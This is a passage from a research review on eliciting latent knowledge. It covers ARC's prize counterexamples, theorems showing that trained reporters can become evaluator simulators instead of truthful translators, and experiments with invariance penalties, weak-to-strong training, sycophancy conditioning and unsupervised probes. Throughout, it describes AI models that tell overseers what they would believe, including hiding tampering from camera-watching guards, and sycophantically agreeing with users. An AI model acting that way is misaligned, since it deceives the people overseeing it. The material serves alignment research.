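Three of them come from a contest that the Alignment Research Center ran in early 2022, which drew 197 entries. The Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of the entries by the counterexample that defeats them. Each entry is a proposal for training a reporter to be a direct translator of the predictor's knowledge and not a human simulator. A counterexample is a conceivable case in which the training produces a human simulator instead. It doesn't have to be likely, because the Center wants a method that works however the predictor reasons.

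### Learning from better and better supervisors

Suppose each supervisor in a sequence $H(1), H(2), \ldots$ is more careful than the one before, perhaps because they have more time or can run more experiments. The trainer has labels from $H(1)$ to $H(N)$ and hopes the student will continue the trend until it reaches the truth.

The counterexample is a student that learns to simulate $H(M)$, a supervisor somewhat more capable than any who labelled the data. This student outperforms all its supervisors, but $H(M)$ may still miss some kinds of tampering. If simulating $H(M)$ is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, training does not favour the translator.

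Extrapolating the supervisors' error rates doesn't help either. Suppose each supervisor corrects some of the previous one's mistakes and adds none, and successive supervisors disagree on 8%, 4% and 2% of inputs. Their error rates could be 16, 8, 4 and 2%, halving towards zero, or 20, 12, 8 and 6%, levelling off at 4%. By the shift argument, the labels can be the same in both cases.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered supervisors with inside information, such as a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. If there are a hundred software flaws to exploit, the operator knows which one he used, while an observer may not think to check it. A student that simulates an ordinary observer therefore gets some labels wrong. A student that simulates an observer who checks all hundred flaws gets those labels right, but it will still miss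 an attack based on physics no person understands.

### Telling the student who is labelling

A second proposal attaches the number $n$ to every label from $H(n)$. A student that simulates a single advanced supervisor then fits the labels badly, because the earlier supervisors made mistakes that the advanced one would not. The student fits them better by learning how the answers depend on $n$, and the trainer can then ask for the answer at a very large $n$. Unlike an invariance penalty, which works best when the student cannot identify its supervisors, this method depends on telling the student which supervisor gave each label.

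The Alignment Research Center objects that the simplest way to fit every value of $n$ is probably to model the process that produced the data. A student that does this behaves badly when $n$ takes a value that the process could never have produced. For example, if a project has had five supervisors and a label is numbered one million, the most likely explanation is a typing error, so the student may answer as one of the five would.

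Harris and colleagues ran a small test of a related idea. They trained a language model on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and stated the viewpoint in each prompt. They then asked for "unbiased" articles, a label that did not appear in the training data. An AI grader scored the model's even-handedness at 64.8%, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the new label recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through training on the biased data.

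In the other experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale from 50% to 150% during training. At 0%, a setting not used in training, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs did not show the effect.

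This was an easier test than the one the counterexample describes. The reward was 1 for correctly contradicting the user and equal to the suggestibility for wrongly agreeing, so honesty earned more reward at every suggestibility below 100%. Under the 0% label, the model only had to do what training had rewarded under other labels, whereas the contest proposal needs the student to extrapolate to a supervisor who knows things that none of the real supervisors know.

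### Requiring reporters to agree

A third proposal is to train several reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and keep those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replies that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that getting even one is most of the difficulty. If training tends to produce simulators, selecting for agreement favours them further.

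For example, suppose that three of ten reporters are translators and the other seven simulate the same shared belief, which is wrong on 10% of inputs. All ten reporters agree on the other 90%. Where the belief is wrong, a translator agrees with two of the other nine reporters and a simulator agrees with six. Across all inputs, average agreement is therefore 92.2% for a translator and 96.7% for a simulator, so selecting for agreement removes the translators.

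Christiano and colleagues say that if they had a powerful model and little time, they would train many reporters, using different methods and data from people who make different mistakes. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any one reporter reported tampering, instead of looking for agreement among them. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails on new cases has most likely failed by giving the answer a person would give, so a lone alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention. This reasoning no longer holds, they add, if the trainer rewards reporters for raising alarms or for being different.

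### Whether simulating people is easier than translating

All three counterexamples rely on cases where simulating people is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. At first sight the reverse seems more likely, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

Christiano and colleagues answer that the dictionary can grow without obvious limit while the model of people stays the same size. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in it see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of a few familiar objects that sit still or move about. If the predictor tracks individual cells, the translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and the length of that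 description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler for large enough objects.

Favoring speed gives the translator a better chance. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to infer from the video what a person would believe. If the training questions are hard enough for people, translation could take less computation than simulation. But it is difficult to find questions that are hard for the simulator and still have reliable labels. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would achieve this, and they left it for further research.

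If the assumption is false, and translation is both simpler and faster than simulation, these counterexamples no longer work. A trainer who penalised complexity and computing time would have reason to expect training to produce the translator, provided the labels contained few enough mistakes. The Alignment Research Center allows for something like this with its most capable simulator, which imitates people helped by AI assistants that earlier assistants helped to train. Such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to learn, or it might be right about everything.

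One prize-winning strategy tries to make the assumption false by starting with a predictor simple enough that direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. The trainer then enlarges the predictor in small steps and favours reporters that change little at each step, hoping that updating the translator is always easier than replacing it with a simulator. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of representing the world. The translator would then have to learn the new representation all at once, and adding a simulator for that part could be easier.

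### Truthfulness, honesty and learnable mistakes

The counterexamples are informal. Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically for a single evaluator, who plays the part of the supervisor. They call an answer truthful if it is correct. An answer is honest if it is the one that the student considers most probable. If $Y$ is the fact in question, $o$ is what the student observes, and $\Pr_A$ stands for the student's own beliefs, then the answer $y$ is honest when

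$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every alternative }\hat y$$

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful, because he lacks information. Another referee has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes they have been bribed. His call is also honest but not truthful, because he has a false picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide once both problems are absent, meaning that the student's observations settle the question and the student is capable enough to use them. For such students, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

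The trainer, however, can reward only answers that the evaluator believes to be true. Write $E$ for the evaluator's answer. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question and some observation in training,

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid o)\ \neq\ \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid o)$$

An evaluator makes learnable mistakes when the best guess about what it will say differs from the best guess about the truth. Occasional unpredictable slips don't count, because the truth is still the best guess about the evaluator's answer. Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable student is an evaluation simulator. A student is robustly capable if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution considered. The proof is that the student earns its reward by matching $E$, so where the two best guesses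 differ, the optimal answer is the evaluator's, not the one the student believes.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. One student learns to say whether code is correct, and another learns to say what the engineer would say. Both are optimal on the training code, but they later give different answers about code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training strategy is indifferent between equally capable students, then for all the developers know, it may produce the one that simulates the engineer.

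The theorem shows that the simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. The theorem about learnable mistakes is more definite, but it applies only to students that have reached the optimum, and real students often stop short of it. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution to the problem, and they list other limits. They consider only questions about the values of variables, and they assume that the student and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the difficulty of translation that concerned Christiano and colleagues. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the student's answers affect nothing except its reward.

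### Whether an invariance penalty escapes the theorems

Extending these results to several supervisors is a matter of reasoning, not a published theorem. A natural way to do so is to let $E$ be the answer of a supervisor drawn at random, in proportion to how many labels each one supplies. In the worked example with three supervisors, the following mistakes are then learnable:

| Training data | Individual quirks | Shared errors |
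|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, identities hidden | not learnable, since two of three labels are right | learnable |
| Supervisor 1 supplies 80%, identities hidden | supervisor 1's are learnable | learnable |
| Identities visible to the student | all are learnable | learnable |

Adding an invariance penalty changes the training objective, so Theorem 5.1 no longer applies as stated. In the second row, a large enough weight on the penalty reduces the copying of supervisor 1. The penalty doesn't help with the shared errors, because the truthful student and the shared-belief student still receive the same penalty, as in the worked example.

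With perfect training labels, both kinds of student fit equally well, so a penalty would only have to break the tie, but a penalty computed from the students' answers in training cannot. If two students give the same answer to every training input, they have the same risk against every supervisor, and so the same variance of risks. They also have the same gradient in IRMv1. For example, if three engineers label the code and all their labels are right, both students have zero risk against each engineer and no penalty, and adding a fourth engineer who is also right doesn't change this.

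A penalty might still affect which student the training produces, because it changes the optimiser's path. That is how penalties slowed memorisation in the coloured-digit experiments. But those experiments involved scattered wrong labels rather than a consistent shared belief, and the formulas give no reason to think the new path would lead to a truthful student.

#### Penalties on internal features

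Two students with identical answers can differ internally, so a penalty on their features could tell them apart. The exact IRM condition could do this because it applies to the features that the final classifier uses, but it can favour the wrong ones. Suppose two guards each label a set of videos, and the diamond is gone in 20% of each set. Fake feeds hide a quarter of the thefts in guard A's videos and three quarters in guard B's. Both guards report exactly what the video shows.

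| Feature | Guard A says "safe" | Guard B says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is gone | 25% | 75% |
| The video shows a diamond | 100% | 100% |

Both guards' labels relate in the same way to the feature that records the appearance, but in different ways to the feature that records the truth. IRM therefore keeps the appearance feature and discards the truth feature, as Patel's result about direct causes would suggest.

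An internal penalty would have to favour truth for a different reason. Christiano and colleagues suggest one based on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it predicts the video, while a human simulator depends on what the video will show. A penalty on using late parts of the computation should therefore count against the simulator.

The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the robber will take it. The simulator can therefore answer earlier than the translator, so the penalty favours the simulator.

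### Truth as the common cause of agreement

The theorems leave room for optimism because they don't rule out a student that has some other tendency towards the truth. One argument for such a tendency is that independent supervisors give similar descriptions of the same object because the object is there, so a student that looks for the best explanation of their agreement might arrive at the facts.

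In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a training proposal on this idea. They would convert most training text into records that someone made a claim, with details such as the source and date. The model would treat the truth of each claim as a separate, hidden variable and estimate its probability from all the evidence. Direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

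In the guard example, unlike an invariance penalty, this allows truthful predictions about the diamond without worsening the model's fit to the labels. "Guard A says the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe" are different statements, so the model can predict every guard's answer perfectly and still predict that the diamond is gone.

The conclusion still depends on evidence outside the guards' reports. Suppose the diamond is in place 90% of the time, a thief has openly taken it 5% of the time, and a fake feed hides a theft the remaining 5%. The guards always notice an open theft and never notice a fake feed. If they all say "safe", the probability that the diamond is there rises to 90/95, about 95%, however many guards there are. Suppose there is also a door log that shows an unexplained entry in 80% of thefts and in 2% of other cases. If the log shows such an entry and every guard says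 "safe", the odds that the diamond is there rather than gone are 90 × 0.02 to 5 × 0.8, so the probability that it is gone is 69%.

The common-cause argument works only if the truth explains something that the supervisors' shared belief does not, and the student has access to it. When supervisors agree because they watched the same video or learned from the same textbook, that shared source explains their agreement just as well as the truth does. Christiano and colleagues suggest examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, to see whether the consistency comes from the predictor's picture of events or from a search for a story that people would find consistent. They call this probably their most exciting approach but admit that it is vague.

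The question about the diamond must also keep its intended meaning where nobody can check the answer. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting text into claims and facts but don't give a finished algorithm. Their guarantees concern the best estimate from the available data, and that estimate can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems like an earlier version of Bengio and colleagues' proposal. Only statements that people or instruments could verify enter the data as facts, so a model might learn "what people could verify" instead of "what is true".

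### Truth as the simpler explanation

A second argument for optimism is that a pretrained student may already represent the truth, which may be simpler for it to use than a model of how people make mistakes. One way to weigh simplicity against fit is to add the length of a student's description to the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels from its answers.

Suppose, ignoring quirks, that 10% of the labels are shared errors. If the truthful student cannot predict where the errors fall, recording them takes about 0.47 bits per label, which is 4,700 bits for 10,000 labels and 470,000 bits for a million. A rule that predicts the errors, such as "believe the video", has a fixed length, so with enough labels the student that includes it has the shorter total. The truthful student keeps the shorter total only if the errors follow no compact rule, or if there are too few labels to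 make up for the rule's length.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how the structure of errors matters. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a model assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

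With random errors, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, scores were between 43.5% and 48.8%, and closer to 50% when the two solutions had the same length. In larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the score moved from 5 points above 50% to 7 points below when a learnable rule decided which wrong answer appeared. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule selected.

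These results fit the expectation that training filters out scattered errors better than systematic ones, but they don't establish that simplicity is the reason. Krestnikov designed two experiments to show that it is, but neither did. In one of them, the models favored the truth over a simple false rule, with a score of 55.6% at the largest size. The setting also made the truth easier to learn than shared error does, because half of the solutions to each problem were correct, whereas supervisors who share an error give no correct labels for the affected inputs.

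Pretraining could make up for the missing labels, but it also makes simulation easier. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter can reuse. Training on people's writing exposes a language model to their misconceptions as well as their knowledge. The argument from simplicity therefore holds only if the truth is easier for the student to find than "what these supervisors would say". Adding supervisors doesn't necessarily help, because a student that models only their shared belief needs just one model, however many supervisors hold that belief.

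Even if training favours truthful answers, too many systematic mistakes in the labels can undo that advantage. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a student needs 10,000 examples to learn direct translation, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. To achieve this, they suggest that the trainer could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, use an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that most influence the student's behaviour. These methods catch mistakes that a person can recognise once they are pointed out.

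### What removing the quirks makes possible

The most modest optimistic claim is that invariance narrows the range of simulators that can survive training, provided that supervisors vary enough and the student cannot tell who is labelling. The remaining students may still share a false belief, but they no longer have individual quirks, so disagreements between them are more informative.

If three reporters each copy one supervisor in the worked example, they disagree on 30 of the 100 inputs. None of the 30 is a shared error, so a trainer who investigated every disagreement would find only quirks. If instead all the reporters are free of quirks, and some are truthful while others simulate the shared belief, they disagree on exactly the 10 inputs where all the supervisors are wrong. Christiano and colleagues' rule of listening to a lone alarm would then work without false alarms.

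At least one reporter has to be truthful for this to work. If each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing a truthful reporter, 20 runs would give an 88% chance of at least one. If the chance is zero, more runs don't help. By Theorem 5.1, the chance is zero for a fully optimised student whenever the training labels contain shared errors that the student can predict. The trainer would therefore have to train only on questions the supervisors can answer reliably, and look for disagreements among the reporters on the rest.

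## Controlled experiments on truth, opinion and supervisor error

According to the theory, an invariance penalty across supervisors can remove their individual quirks but not their shared errors. A direct test would train students under this penalty on labels whose shared errors the experimenters know, but nobody appears to have published one. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses a similar set-up, with several simulated annotators and, in some runs, only one randomly chosen label kept for each example. However, its method protects against a mistaken estimate of the true label and does not penalise a classifier for fitting some annotators better than others.

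### What a direct test would look like

The test needs questions that the student can already answer, because otherwise a wrong answer could come from ignorance instead of imitation. Experimenters could train a copy of the student on clean labels and keep only the kinds of question that this copy gets right. They would hide the correct answers from all the other students. Scoring would still require those answers, because disagreement between supervisors does not reveal the error they share, as Li and Cai showed.

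The next step is to make three supervisors by changing correct labels according to rules. With true-or-false statements, supervisor 1 might mislabel every statement that contains a number, supervisor 2 every statement that contains "not", and supervisor 3 every statement that names a country. All three would mislabel every statement about medicine. Dropping any statement that fits two rules keeps the groups separate. The rules should also swap roles between runs, so that sometimes only one supervisor is wrong about medicine. Otherwise, students might copy the shared error more than the individual ones only because medicine is easy to recognise.

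All the students should do well on statements that no rule covers. On the others, each kind of student has its own pattern of accuracy:

| Student | Supervisor 1's quirks | Supervisor 2's quirks | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared-belief student | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Copier of supervisor 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Supervisor-conditioned simulator, input points to supervisor 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
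| Supervisor-conditioned simulator, input points to supervisor 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The copier and the supervisor-conditioned simulator behave identically when the input indicates supervisor 1. To distinguish them, experimenters have to change the clue about who is labelling, such as a name in the prompt, while keeping the statement the same. The main version of the experiment should contain no such clue. Assigning statements to supervisors at random helps prevent such clues, as does showing the student one labelled example at a time, since Chen and colleagues found annotators much harder to identify from one annotation than from many.

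Experiments should also compare students trained with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, at a wide range of penalty weights, with a student trained on equally weighted supervisors. In the worked example, equal weighting removed the quirks without any penalty, so beating pooled training on skewed data would be little evidence for the penalty. It would also help to keep every supervisor at 80% accuracy while raising the shared part of their errors from none to all. Any change in the results would then come from the overlap, because the labels would be just as accurate. Another version could scatter the same number of errors at random, which students can only memorise.

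Testing students against a supervisor they have never seen would reduce the need for clean labels, and it would catch a student that had copied the quirks of individual supervisors. Geva and colleagues similarly recommend that test sets in general include examples from people who contributed nothing to the training set. But if the new supervisor is also wrong about medicine, the shared-belief student will agree with this supervisor more often than the truthful student does, so the test would rank the truthful student lower.

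The theory predicts that the penalised student and the equally weighted student will do equally badly on medicine. If both do well, their prior knowledge has outweighed the labels, and the penalty does not explain the result. The experiment would support the idea that invariance favours truth only if the penalised student did better on medicine than the equally weighted one, over many runs and with the rules in different roles. With 1,000 test statements per group, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points, so differences between training runs would probably be the larger source of uncertainty.

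### Invariance penalties on text

There is better evidence that IRM removes what varies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested it on text, with data sources as the environments. The researchers froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained a linear classifier on its output, using either pooled training or IRMv1. The tasks were to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thriller plots from romance plots.

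One set-up made 20% of the labels noisy, then inserted a marker word before common words such as "the" and "of". The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other, and never in the final test.

| Task | Marker as in training: pooled | IRMv1 | Marker reversed: pooled | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| News topics | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
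| Film plots | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |

The researchers also created shortcuts through a hidden common cause and through biased selection of examples. Across the nine combinations of task and shortcut, IRMv1 gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when it did not.

A trainer whose supervisors had quirks like the marker would want these gains but might not detect them. Without clean labels, the trainer could only measure how well each student predicts the supervisors' answers. The columns with the marker as in training correspond to that measurement, and IRMv1 scores worse in them on every task.

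The researchers then varied how much the marker's reliability differed between the environments. A small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the marker, and larger differences tended to help more. With no difference, the two environments are statistically identical, so IRM reduces to pooled training. An error that all supervisors make is likewise a shortcut that doesn't differ between environments. This is probably the closest that published experiments come to the shared-error half of the direct test.

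IRMv1 also held up well as the researchers made more of the labels noisy. This is only limited reassurance, because the student can't learn a rule from this kind of noise, but it could learn one from a supervisor who is wrong about every statement on medicine.

Results were more mixed when the shortcuts were less artificial. In a set of biographies, the person's gender was the typical one for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test. Over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

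The researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name into film reviews as a sign of positive sentiment and Adam Sandler's as a sign of negative sentiment. With pooled training, accuracy was 75.9% on unmodified reviews and 57.4% when the name contradicted the review's sentiment. With a penalty weight of 100, accuracy was 71.6% and 67.1%. This penalty made the classifier less sensitive to the names but worse at ordinary reviews, and overall accuracy across the test conditions fell from 73.9% with pooled training to 70.4%. A weight of 10 raised overall accuracy to 74.5%, but a trainer would need clean labels to find out that this smaller weight was better.

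None of these experiments had supervisors who contradicted one another about the same text. The classifiers were also linear, and the researchers caution that IRM can behave differently in larger models, which have enough capacity to satisfy the penalty without gaining the intended robustness.

### Several weak supervisors, or one biased one

Other experiments also use several weak supervisors, but they weight the supervisors instead of penalising differences between them. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that ordinary weak-to-strong training fails when the data shift, often leaving the student worse than its weak supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much to weight each weak model while training the student. On shifted data, it beat the alternatives by over 30% in tasks that included image classification, text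 classification and preference learning. It also gave more weight to the more accurate weak models.

This is good evidence that training can discount a poor supervisor. But no set of weights removes an error that every supervisor makes. It is also unclear what weights training would produce if most of the weak models shared an error. In that case, Berti-Equille's estimators rated the wrong agents as reliable.

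A supervisor can also pick up a bias from its own training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies when a student overcomes such a bias. Among photographs of cows and camels, for example, cows on sand are a minority group because most cows stand on grass. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data and $\eta_u$ its share of the data the supervisor labels for the student. The paper analyses a linear model in which the student's features separate the animal from the background better than the supervisor's do. If the two shares are equal, the student always beats the supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ grows. Experiments on image benchmarks agreed with the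 theory.

In this model, both the supervisor and the student could represent the truth exactly. The supervisor makes mistakes only because it learned from a limited number of noisy examples. We can therefore learn little from this analysis about false beliefs that the supervisor would keep no matter how much it saw, such as the guards' belief in a well-made fake feed.

When the student fails to improve, Liu and colleagues suggest retraining it on the answers it is most confident about, with a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels. This brought consistent gains across ten supervisor-student pairs and doesn't require anyone to mark which examples belong to the minority. But when errors are shared, it could make the labels worse. In the worked example, keeping only the confident answers of the student that recognised disputed inputs would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to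 14%.

### Which mistakes students copy

A student can simulate its supervisor only if it can learn the supervisor's mistakes. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), recent theory shows that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows them to be corrected, for example when wrongly labelled examples lie close to correctly labelled ones.

The original weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 gave some reason for optimism. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students, even though they trained on the same labels and had more capacity to fit them. One explanation is that a small language model's mistakes are hard for another model to reproduce. If so, the result depends on the kind of mistake, and the researchers explored this in an appendix.

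Researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The supervisor used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle copy the supervisor exactly. After training on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels instead contained the same number of mistakes placed at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The researchers then added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student reproduced the supervisor's own mistakes but not the random ones, and was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

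That last result resembles the theory's prediction that when a student cannot tell its supervisors apart, their individual quirks average out and their shared errors remain.

In the most extreme case, the researchers appended the supervisor's answer to each question. The share of the performance gap that students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A modified loss that encourages students to trust their own confident answers had recovered about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it recovered only 0.046 here. The researchers warned that later models, trained on a great deal of human writing, may imitate human mistakes much more easily than the students in these experiments imitated the mistakes of small models. Today's models are far more capable, so the encouraging trend from 2023 may not carry over to human supervisors.

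Li and Cai make the same point with a small calculation. It compares two cases in which the supervisors have the same mean squared error, 5, and the same overall pattern of error sizes. The student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the largest component of the supervisors' error, and 6 in the other case. A trainer could not tell which case applies by measuring the supervisors' accuracy.

Newer evidence suggests that the form of the labels matters too. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to reproduce school pupils' misconceptions. The models needed supervision on the individual steps of a solution to learn a misconception. Without it, three families of model showed the intended misconception less than 30% of the time, even after up to 1,600 training examples. Models that learned a single misconception also became worse at solving problems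 correctly.

Supervisors who give only yes-or-no answers may therefore pass on fewer of their misconceptions than supervisors who explain their answers. That would be a drawback of asking for explanations, which trainers often want for other reasons. But the experiment does not show whether a model learns a misconception more readily when several supervisors share it, and a model might learn rules simpler than a pupil's faulty method without seeing the steps.

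### Probes that find an opinion

Another approach ignores the supervisors' labels and looks inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Contrast-consistent search, a method for training probes without labels, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It gives the model each question twice, once with "yes" appended and once with "no". Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probe's outputs for the two versions. For each question, training minimises

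$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to everything. As with an invariance penalty, the idea is to specify a property that the truth has and search for whatever has it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this property isn't unique to truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as having an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not. Set $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. The first term becomes $[h-h]^2=0$. The second is also zero, because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. A probe for even numbers of letters therefore gets the same perfect score as a probe for truth.

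The proof does not show which feature training will find, so the paper also reports experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

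They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert everyone agrees with and said she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Yet a probe trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the reviews was still there.

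A subtler version of the experiment is closer to the case of a supervisor with a quirk. The model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the answer she would have given about companies, and these probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods still mostly identified the right topic.

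Farquhar and colleagues mention a rival explanation for the experiment with stated opinions. The word "positive" or "negative" appears in both Alice's opinion and the appended answer, so the probe may only detect whether the two words match, without representing anyone's beliefs. Under either explanation, the probe doesn't detect the sentiment of the review.

They expect the problem to outlast these methods. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups and cultures believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Beliefs shared by all supervisors would be another such set. However, these experiments involved no training on supervisors' labels, so they test methods for finding truth inside a model, not how a student generalises.

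#### A wider range of methods and distractions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried more methods on more realistic distractions. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. They then marked one of the two at random, in one of three ways:

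| Added to a randomly chosen solution | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | most methods lost over 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | most methods stayed within 5 points |
| A change of tense | most methods stayed within 2 points |

An endorsement therefore interfered with the methods much more than a superficial change to the text did. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent to the model, and that someone's agreement is more prominent than punctuation.

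The same pattern appeared with political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political label better than the factual one, as they should. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, most methods' answers still matched the political label better.

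One of the methods trained a probe on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would learn about truth in general. This probe also followed political leaning on the factual question. That is a problem for the plan to train only on questions that supervisors can answer reliably, since the student may not apply the intended concept to other questions.

Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by either its agreement with the rest or its accuracy on the easy task. Some of these ensembles were the only methods that did not favour political leaning over correctness on the factual question, but they did not reliably solve the problem on the other datasets. The comparison left out weak-to-strong methods and any fine-tuning of the model itself, so a student trained on several supervisors' labels might behave differently.

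### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues take the opposite approach in Evaluation-Conditioned Training, describing the evaluator to the model instead of hiding who is labelling. In their arithmetic experiment, the descriptions cut the average rate at which the model wrongly agreed with a user from 47.9% to 21.6%.

That average covers six runs in which the model learned to respond to the description and three in which it remained as sycophantic as before. The untrained model had wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time. If the three failed runs stayed near that figure, the six successful ones must have averaged about 9%. Overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across runs. A trainer without clean labels might not know whether their run had succeeded.

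Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards removed the benefit, and the model wrongly agreed 47.6% of the time. The improvement therefore came from the link between description and reward, not from the extra text. When Harris and colleagues varied the description at test time, the model wrongly agreed more often as the described evaluator became more suggestible, including at settings it had not seen in training.

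In the experiment on political articles, the descriptions raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still well below the untrained model's 82.0%. But the untrained model refused requests much more often (8.7% of the time, against 0.5% after training with descriptions). Harris and colleagues say the gains may have been inflated because the AI grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles.

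In both experiments, the flaw varied across training examples, so the model could learn the effect of each description. If every supervisor made the same error and nobody had noticed it, no description would mention it. Asking for an ideal judge would then require the extrapolation that the Alignment Research Center considers unreliable.

Descriptions might still help with a shared error that people know about but cannot correct case by case. In the direct test, the experimenters could describe supervisor 1 as "unreliable about numbers and medicine", and replace "numbers" with the relevant quirk for each of the other two. The student would learn that labels on statements with numbers are wrong only when the description mentions numbers. It might then infer that "medicine" signals wrong labels on medical statements, even though every supervisor's description contains the word, and give the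 true answer when the trainer omits it from the description. An invariance penalty cannot use such knowledge, so this version would be worth running alongside the others.

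## Measurements of how much error supervisors share

An invariance penalty can remove only errors that vary between supervisors. In the worked example with 100 inputs, half of each supervisor's errors were specific to that supervisor, but that figure was arbitrary. Researchers have measured real figures on tasks with known answers by giving many supervisors the same questions and checking which ones each got wrong.

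### Nine model judges

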